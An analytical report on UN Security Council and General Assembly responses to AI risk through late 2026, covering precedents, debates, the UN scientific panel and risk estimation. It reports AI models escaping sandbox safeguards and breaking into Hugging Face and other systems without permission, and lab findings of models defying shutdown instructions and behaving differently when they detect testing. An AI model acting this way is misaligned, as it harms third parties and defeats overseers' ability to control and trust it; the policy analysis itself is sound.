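The Security Council can give governments orders, whereas WHO can only recommend measures in a pandemic. Council members have held at least one formal meeting on AI every year since 2023, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed them in September 2026. The Council has not yet declared AI a threat to the peace or imposed any duties on states because of it.

### What the Council can do

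Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as trade sanctions (Article 41) or authorise the use of force (Article 42), and Article 25 obliges all 193 member states to carry out its decisions. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so in practice a situation counts as one if the Council's members agree that it does.

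A Security Council decision to act on AI needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). Holding a meeting is a procedural matter, which no member can veto. Nine members can therefore have the Council discuss AI as often as they like, even if a permanent member blocks any action on it.

Suppose an AI system escapes from the company testing it and starts shutting down hospital networks in several countries, while the company's home government refuses to intervene. The Council could determine that this is a threat to the peace, then order that government to shut the system down. It could also require all other states to stop firms on their territory from supplying the system with computing power. These orders would bind governments, not companies, so each government would need its own laws to enforce them. If the company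 were American or Chinese, its home government could veto these measures.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and the climate veto

The drafters of the Charter had wars between states in mind, but the Council has since treated other dangers as threats too. Three votes show how far its members have been willing to go in response to non-military dangers.

| Subject | Vote | How the text described the problem | What it asked for |
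|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, resolution 2177 | 18 September 2014, unanimous | A threat to international peace and security | Aid, and an end to general travel restrictions on the affected countries |
| COVID-19, resolution 2532 | 1 July 2020, unanimous | Likely to endanger international peace and security | A halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda |
| Climate change, draft by Ireland and Niger | 13 December 2021, 12 to 2 with 1 abstention, Russian veto | A factor that can worsen or prolong conflicts | Regular attention to climate risks in conflict prevention |

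The Ebola resolution is the most useful precedent for AI because the epidemic was not an attack. Council members worried that it would undo West African countries' recovery from recent civil wars. By the same reasoning, the Council could call an AI accident a threat because of its effect on the stability of states, without proving that anyone intended it. But the resolution mostly urged governments to help, and it imposed no sanctions.

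The Council's COVID-19 resolution used weaker wording than its Ebola resolution and came 153 days after WHO declared an international emergency, compared with 41 days for Ebola. By then, governments had reported about half a million COVID-19 deaths. The United States and China had spent much of that time arguing over whether the text should mention WHO. The pandemic was far larger than the Ebola epidemic, so the size of a danger evidently does not determine how fast the Council responds.

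Russia vetoed the climate draft even though it would not have required anyone to cut emissions. India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia and India argued that climate change belonged in the UN climate talks, where every country has a seat. AI is more like climate change than Ebola, because a few powerful countries produce most of the hazard, the danger is disputed, and other UN bodies already deal with the subject.

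### The first two meetings

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. He urged governments to shape the global governance of AI because the technology "knows no borders", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). The briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng spoke most directly about existential risk, telling members that AI carried a risk of human extinction and suggesting that the Council consider a working group on AI.

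China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. Brazil, then an elected member, wanted the Council to stay alert without treating AI mainly as a security matter. It preferred the General Assembly, where all states take part. Members adopted no text and did not set up the working group.

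The United States called the next meeting, in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Guterres warned against leaving humanity's fate to an algorithm. The other briefers were less alarmed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, spoke in favor of open-source models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called for more public and international research. The choice of briefers can thus determine how much members hear about extinction, and the country that calls a meeting has a lot of influence over that choice.

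This meeting also ended without an agreed text. Two months earlier, however, the Council had adopted a presidential statement, a non-binding text that all fifteen members must accept. In it, the members promised to consider more systematically how scientific developments affect peace and security. The statement concerns science in general, but it is the closest the Council has come to a common position on AI.

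### September 2025

South Korea organised a larger debate on 24 September 2025, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that reliably follow instructions. He listed loss of human control, malicious use in bioweapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power among the dangers. Yejin Choi of Stanford was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models.

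The permanent members' positions had little in common. The United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among several "dangers to progress", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. China wanted a consensus on global governance. Britain expected "super-powerful AI" and saw resilience as the answer. France wanted AI to serve peace, and Russia talked mostly about jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries.

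Several elected members from developing countries were more worried about unequal power than about extinction. Somalia warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of global capacity to store and process data. Pakistan gave the most concrete security warning. Its defence minister said autonomous munitions had been used in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, and that AI leaves leaders less time to calm a crisis.

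The debate produced no Council text. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council, had noted before the debate that members disagreed about what role the Council should have. On 31 December, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The other eleven Council members did not sign it.

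### The AI executives in September 2026

France called the meeting of 23 September 2026 in response to accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI models had got around the safeguards meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had also entered a company's systems without permission. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that such models could act outside the limits their designers had set and were therefore a real threat.

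*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this as the first Council meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. That argument is legally safe because resolution 1540 already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace. But it concerns misuse by people, and the July accidents involved models that nobody had told to attack. The Ebola resolution would have been a better precedent for those accidents.

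Barrot chaired, and the briefers gave stronger warnings than at any earlier meeting. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members they faced an "unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

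Members had reason to treat this testimony with some care. Amodei and Altman know their systems better than any diplomat, and their warnings carry some weight because they invite regulation of their own products. But strict testing standards may also burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued that open-source tools were the better defence, which also suits his company. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) quotes him as saying that his company had been "attacked by AI" but had also used AI to defend itself.

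Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and France called for an international framework (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).

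Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an elected member of the Council, said that developing countries should not simply receive standards "that they did not adequately participate in shaping" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*). Ishaq Dar, foreign minister of Pakistan, which was also on the Council, warned that week that AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race" (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality*, 2026).

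The meeting does not appear to have produced an agreed text, which is unsurprising because the United States had plainly rejected new international structures. Barrot later described the meeting as the first stage of a regulatory effort that would take time.

### Since October 2026

France took its next step outside the Council on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in support of an appeal for independent assessments and better incident reporting. Developers pledged to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

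The Council returned to the subject on 24 November in an open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as describing the use of AI in nuclear command systems as a "recipe for catastrophe". Loss of control had been the main subject in September. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reported that in November he emphasised three other risks: AI on the battlefield, false information and an "uncontrolled race" between companies and countries.

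Pakistan's ambassador made one of the more specific requests, asking that decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control and that states never use AI to target nuclear command and communications systems (News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). Nuclear-armed states could agree to that without settling anything else about AI, though compliance would be hard to check. No draft resolution on AI seems to have reached a vote in the Council since October.

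### The General Assembly's texts on military AI

Unlike the Security Council, the General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, it stressed the urgent need to address lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later, in resolution 79/62, it arranged informal consultations in New York. Resolution 79/239, also from December 2024, covers military AI more broadly. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these systems from design to use, and again asked for governments' views.

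Support was very broad. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) reports 164 votes in favour of the 2023 text and 165 in favour of the 2024 text on military AI. These appear to be the counts from the Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia voted against both. None of the three resolutions prohibits a weapon or requires a state to disclose one, and the law that resolution 79/239 affirms bound armies before the vote.

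States have spent years in Geneva discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the talks work by consensus, so a single military power can hold them up. The political scientist Denise Garcia notes in the foundation's chapter on military AI that the General Assembly could take over the negotiations and decide by a two-thirds majority. The main military powers might then refuse to join. In September 2025 Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still calling for negotiations to begin, so states will almost certainly miss his deadline.

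The three texts also do not cover the accidents of summer 2026. They apply to armed forces and weapons, but the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a private company and were being tested at the time.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the September meeting, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the China–US AI dialogue. Arab News reported that, before the announcement, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security matters.

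The arrangement could matter more than another Council debate. If an AI agent from one of the two countries attacked a power network in the other, a prompt explanation might keep the victim from treating it as an act of war. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow had a similar purpose. But the arrangement appears to commit the two governments only to communicate, with no obligation to test or limit their models or accept inspections. Each government will presumably decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to mention.

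A bilateral channel also leaves out other victims. Barrot describes Hugging Face as a Franco-American platform, so France had an interest in the July attack. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Neither France nor Australia would see a message between Washington and Beijing unless one of those two governments shared it.

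### Should the Council treat AI as a threat to the peace?

The best reason for using the Council is that its decisions bind every state, whereas companies and governments can ignore the Paris appeal. The Council can also act quickly. It adopted resolution 1373, which obliges all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, 17 days after the September 2001 attacks on the United States. A treaty would normally take years to negotiate and ratify.

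The Council acted that fast because the permanent members agreed. When two of them disagreed over COVID-19, it took 153 days to act. Its first meeting on the Hugging Face attack came 72 days after the attack ended, and members had no decision to vote on. A fast-moving AI system could do most of its damage in far less time. The Council is therefore better placed to set rules in advance or organise help afterwards than to stop an accident in progress.

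The veto is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for Ebola. No permanent member was the source of the Ebola epidemic, but the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and each can block any measure against its own companies. Supporters of Council action can answer that the two countries sometimes share an interest, since neither gains if a terrorist group uses AI to make a biological weapon. A resolution on that danger could also bind the other 191 states. This argument is convincing for terrorism but much weaker for the risk that Bengio described, which starts inside the laboratories.

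Rivalry also affects what governments are willing to say in the chamber. In September, Kratsios and Fu publicly criticised each other's approaches while their governments were privately preparing an agreement on incidents. Governments may find it easier to cooperate on accidents in private. The Council could still help by endorsing such an agreement and asking the two countries to send incident notices to other states as well. Even the United States might accept that, since it would not create a global regulator.

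Brazil's 2023 complaint about exclusion is hard to answer. The 178 states outside the Council must obey its decisions but cannot vote on them. Some of these states can speak in open debates, and seven of the ten elected members can together block a resolution by withholding their votes, but neither gives a country in Africa or South America the influence it has in the General Assembly. Exclusion is easier to justify for a short emergency order than for permanent rules on a technology that every country will use.

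Another worry is that calling AI a security threat may feed an arms race. A government that hears AI described as decisive in war has a reason to build more of it and keep its work secret. The race began outside the Council. The day before the September meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The subject of debate probably matters more than the venue. Debating battlefield advantage encourages rivals to compete, but models that escape their owners' control are a problem they share, since an escaped model can harm the country that built it.

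The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the September meeting, finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and struggles to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. It calls the meaning of Article 39 for AI "underdeveloped". The permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body, so the centre recommends regular briefings on AI and better use of existing expert groups. Security Council Report (2026) reached a similar view in March, but wanted a working group that included participants from outside governments.

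Regular briefings seem the most useful of these ideas for now. They would not require members to call AI a threat, and they would teach ambassadors what questions to ask before a serious incident occurs. A formal determination under Article 39 makes more sense for a particular event, such as an escaped system that a government refuses to shut down, than for AI in general. Members could agree beforehand on what kind of event would justify one, though the United States would probably resist even that.

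Guterres has repeatedly argued in the Security Council that AI threatens international peace, but the members have not endorsed the idea, so it remains at the level of a secretariat report. In the General Assembly, states have adopted resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. The US–China channel could become a standing procedure if both governments use it, but it would belong to them and not to the UN. None of these efforts has created a binding duty specific to AI.

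## The General Assembly's scientific panel and dialogue on AI

While the Security Council debated AI without agreeing on a text, the General Assembly set up two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year. In 2026 the panel warned of catastrophic outcomes and loss of control, but the main themes of the first Dialogue were skills, human rights and unequal access to AI.

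### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

A group of experts advising the UN called for the panel in September 2024. They wanted it to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and argued that AI could not be left "to the whims of markets alone", according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future, in which they decided to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue but left the details for later.

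Settling those details took eleven months. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, passed on 26 August 2025 without a vote. It sets these rules for the panel:

- Forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity.
- The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members.
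- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- The panel publishes an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus briefs on single subjects when it sees a need.
- The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year.

Employees of AI companies may serve on the panel if they disclose their interests. The resolution gives the panel no budget of its own. The UN secretariat has to support it from existing resources, and other money comes from voluntary contributions, which must be made public. So far the donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. Companies could contribute too, but none is listed as a donor.

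More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, for terms from February 2026 to February 2029, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The other 74 states abstained or did not vote, so support was narrower than it had been for the resolution. The United States has made the clearest case against UN work of this kind, telling the Security Council that it rejects central control of AI by international bodies. That objection has some force against a body that might one day set rules, but little against a panel that is not allowed even to recommend them.

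The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the panel, and no other country has more than one. Eight members, a fifth of the total, come from African countries, whose researchers have written very little of the English-language literature on existential and global catastrophic risk. The panel therefore partly addresses the earlier worry that a few Western institutions decide which dangers the UN discusses.

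The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

### What the panel found

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and finished a report in about three months, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations published it on 1 July as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its topics range from crop forecasts to chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts, and severe risks take up a small part of it.

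The panel warns that AI is improving faster than methods of managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main ways this could happen. People with little skill could use AI for cyberattacks, biological attacks or financial manipulation, or people could lose control of highly autonomous systems. The panel adds that groups of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) may create new risks when they interact. It does not define a catastrophe, set a death toll or discuss human extinction.

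Its evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In a few weeks of testing, advanced AI models found many unknown flaws in widely used software. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in a video program, was 16 years old and in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Engineers can check claims like these against the code. But the claims show how well AI finds weaknesses, which helps defenders as well as attackers, and most of the figures come from Anthropic and Mozilla, which had worked together on the testing.

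The case that people could lose control of AI relies mostly on laboratory experiments. In some, AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In others, models detected that they were being tested, so they could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. The panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are still underdeveloped. That is probably right, but its governance chapter cites only a theoretical paper from 2015 to support this, which cannot show what methods exist in 2026.

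The panel says AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but it lists the extent of the danger among its evidence gaps. That caution seems fair, given that the trial with 153 novices described earlier found no clear benefit from the chatbots of mid-2025.

Panel members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect anyone to endorse every point. They handle disagreement best in the chapter on the economy, where forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages. They explain which assumptions cause the difference. They give no comparable range for loss of control and do not explain why some researchers think it unlikely. This is a weakness because the panel describes its task as documenting disagreement as well as consensus.

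Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The statement is true, but governments learn little from it because it would hold whether the chance were one in ten or one in a million. The panel could not have calculated the probability, but it could have reported the range of expert estimates.

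The panel is more helpful on timing. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late. An example soon followed.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. Most of these countries will never build a leading AI model, which probably explains much of what followed.

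The two co-chairs had somewhat different hopes for the meeting. Egriselda López of El Salvador stressed open participation, while Rein Tammsaar of Estonia wanted AI to become a global public good with "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", as IT-Online reported. Tammsaar also hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

The second day included a session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that UNDRR and the UN's computing centre helped to run it. UNDRR therefore took part in the main UN discussion of AI safety a year after revising its hazard list without adding an entry for AI.

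In their summary, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the first as AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is lasting inequalities in computing power, data and skills. CADE lists the recurring themes as these inequalities, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. Its list does not include loss of control or catastrophic misuse, although the panel had presented both to the same audience.

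According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, some civil society groups wanted the summary to include red lines prohibiting mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Even if the co-chairs had included all five, the prohibitions would not have bound governments, because the summary is the co-chairs' own text.

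### The report on AI agents

Within a week of the Dialogue, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The panel, which has the right to publish on single subjects, presented a report on AI agents and loss of control in September, about ten weeks after the break-in, which is fast for a UN body. The Security Council met on AI the same week.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. This definition includes events far less severe than an existential catastrophe. A single agent that ignores commands for an afternoon might meet it without doing any damage. This makes the definition useful, because governments can count such events and learn from them before a large one occurs.

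Bengio named three conditions for losing control: a goal that differs from what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had been met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The attack is better evidence than the experiments in the July report, because the victim was a real company and nobody had told the agents to attack it. But the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately missing, so we cannot infer how often an ordinary AI office assistant would do the same. It is harder to dispute the panel's other point, that people's eventual success in stopping this attack does not show they could stop the next one, especially if future agents are better at hiding what they do.

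Several members also urged calmer discussion of AI risk. A former Anthropic researcher had just said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by 2030. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Her employer has an interest in calmer talk, but the other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, does not, and she made a similar point when she complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing much. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. The panel's next annual report, due for the New York Dialogue in May 2027, would be much more useful if it made that distinction for each severe risk.

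### Speed and authority

The advisers who proposed the panel had the IPCC in mind, but governments created something closer to the International AI Safety Report. That report began with the governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

| Body | What governments do | Who decides the wording | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary | Governments and scientists, line by line | A full assessment every five to eight years |
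| International AI Safety Report | Nominate an advisory panel | The experts | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| UN panel on AI | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | The members | A report every year and briefs in between |

Governments approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, by consensus. A government that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dispute it later, which is a large part of the IPCC's authority. This process takes time and sometimes softens the wording. The sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. If scientists had begun an AI assessment when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and taken as long, they would publish it in about 2030.

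The International AI Safety Report avoids this delay. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that more than 100 contributors had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but none had to approve the text. The UN panel works in much the same way, but it covers a broader subject and has a mandate from the whole Assembly.

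That mandate gives the panel some authority, but less than the IPCC has. Governments chose its members but had no say in the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's views. A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore dismiss it as the opinion of 40 individuals. Working quickly also led to some careless errors. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while the main text uses 1940 for the same comparison. The panel also reports a 1,000% surge in Firefox fixes, although its own figures imply about 1,300% to 2,000%. These errors do not affect the main conclusions, but line-by-line review would probably have caught them.

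Agreement between the two AI assessments should also count for less than it seems to, because they are not independent sources. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several central claims, including the evidence dilemma.

Copying the IPCC's approval process would still be a mistake. If every government could veto any sentence, the United States or China could remove a finding about its own companies, and the rest might be out of date by the time it was published. The "common understandings" planned for 2027 would work better, because scientists would summarize the evidence and governments would negotiate separately over what to conclude from it.

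### Access first or severe risks first

Many developing countries want the UN to deal first with access to AI, the skills to use it and the harm it already does. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for financing, measurable progress and help building capacity. The panel's figures support these countries' case. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15%. A UN trade and development report cited by the panel found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

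Present harms can also be deadly. The panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health minister whose nurses rely on such a tool has good reason to fix it before worrying about an AI system that escapes its owners' control.

Those who would put severe risks first, including Bengio and some European governments in the Security Council, can answer that some catastrophes, unlike a bad translation, cannot be undone. Such catastrophes would also harm countries without their own AI industry. The panel considers the global South more vulnerable to misuse because countries there have fewer resources to limit the damage.

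The Assembly included both AI safety and development. Resolution 79/325 lists safe and trustworthy AI first among the Dialogue's subjects and capacity gaps second, but gives sustainable development and closing digital divides as the overall purpose. In September 2026, Guterres likewise spoke of stronger safeguards for increasingly powerful systems and promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for infrastructure and skills in developing countries, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026).

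This is partly diplomatic presentation, but some measures serve both goals. AI models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. A testing institute in Nairobi could test whether a model mistranslates medical advice in Swahili and whether it will help a Swahili speaker write malware. Such an institute would help less with loss of control, because that risk may begin inside a company before a model is released, and governments mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share.

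Models that anyone can download let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to local needs, and no foreign company can cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after its release. The panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none". For closed models, it rates that ability as high as it can be, "but currently insufficient". The resolution lists both safe AI and open-source AI among the Dialogue's subjects, so governments will eventually have to decide how capable a model can be before open release becomes too dangerous, a question that funding for capacity will not settle.

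### The limit to non-military matters

Governments tightened the limit on military subjects during negotiations. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied them to the resolution, and the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended them to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The final text kept that wording.

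The drafts do not show who asked for this exception, but it probably helped the resolution pass without a vote. Military powers are reluctant to let outside scientists examine their weapons, and Russia had voted against the Assembly's texts on military AI. States had made similar exceptions for armed conflict in the UN's disaster terminology and in the Pact's definition of global shocks.

The exception is harder to apply to AI, because the same model can serve a hospital, a criminal and an army. The panel takes the exception to exclude chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". It can therefore study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether the same chatbot would help a secret government laboratory, even though the advice and the pathogen could be identical. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which was far larger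 than any terrorist group's, would have been outside the panel's remit.

The panel's non-military remit still lets it assess capabilities that matter to armed forces, since what a model can do does not depend on who uses it. If the panel reports that a model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, both armed forces and grid operators can use that finding. But the panel cannot study how armed forces use such models, including whether commanders trust them too much or whether two rival systems could escalate a crisis before anyone intervenes. The Assembly has asked governments for their views on military AI but has not appointed scientists to assess the evidence. A second panel with a military remit would fill this gap, though armed forces would have little reason to give it data.

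The panel and the Dialogue are standing procedures on our levels of adoption, because they now report and meet every year without fresh negotiation. The panel's warnings about catastrophe rank lower, as an outside study, because its members wrote them in a personal capacity and neither the UN nor any government has endorsed them. No state or company has a duty to answer the panel's questions or act on its findings. The panel and the Dialogue may also be temporary, since the Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

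## What changes in risk thinking when the hazard is a technology

The UN's scientific panel can assess the dangers of AI, but disaster officials would have to plan for some of them, and their methods were developed for floods, storms and earthquakes. Those methods depend on assumptions that planners seldom state, because the assumptions rarely fail for such hazards. The table lists seven of these assumptions, with a short verdict on each for engineered pathogens and for AI.

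| Assumption | Engineered pathogens | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency is a guide to probability | Partly, since natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents leave a record | Hardly at all |
| The hazard has a place | In the first weeks | Only the hardware does |
| Unaffected neighbours can help | If some countries keep the disease out | Not if they depend on the same system |
| Recovery and learning follow | After all but the worst events | After all but the worst events |
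| The state owns the risk | Partly, since states license and run laboratories | Mostly not, since companies hold the controls and records |
| The hazard does not adapt to defences | No | No |
| A review every few years is fast enough | For known diseases, but not for new design tools | No |

### Probability without a record

A town can estimate its flood risk by counting past floods. But global catastrophes are so rare, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, that researchers have little data and few chances to learn from past events. For natural hazards, our long survival offers some reassurance. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so if nature had a constant yearly chance of wiping us out, we could be 95% confident that it was below about 1 in 100,000. The true chance may be somewhat higher, because only a species that survived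 can make this calculation. The same calculation doesn't help planners with AI, because the four years since ChatGPT appeared rule out only a yearly chance above 53%.

Biotechnology has only a partial record of past events. Health officials can count laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks, but a pathogen that nobody has made yet has no past escapes to count.

When a hazard has no historical record, researchers rely on judgement. The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Sundaram and Mani report that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers. Those three figures add up to 1 in 6, so Ord attributes almost all of the risk to human activity.

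Ord acknowledges "significant uncertainties". The risk researcher Seth Baum objected in 2022 that Ord's figures are subjective and take too little account of the evidence in his book and in the wider literature. The first objection is not very damaging, because any probability for an unprecedented event is partly a judgement. The second is more serious, because if a number does not follow from stated evidence, critics cannot tell which step to dispute and governments cannot tell when to revise it.

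*Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes Ord's figures as his assessment of "comparative likelihood". Using them to compare risks is safer, because a government could accept that AI is more dangerous than volcanoes without accepting his exact estimate of 1 in 10 for AI.

Even the ranking is open to dispute, though. Ord gives volcanoes a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, who also co-wrote the review, argued in 2022 that this wildly understates the danger and put their own figure at 1 in 6. (It is a coincidence that this equals Ord's total for all causes.) But their 1 in 6, like the volcanic figure in the 2023 note on escalating hazards, is probably the chance of a very large eruption, not of a catastrophe. Both numbers could be right if about one such eruption in 1,667 led to an existential catastrophe:

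1/6 eruptions a century × 1/1,667 catastrophes per eruption = 1/10,000 catastrophes a century

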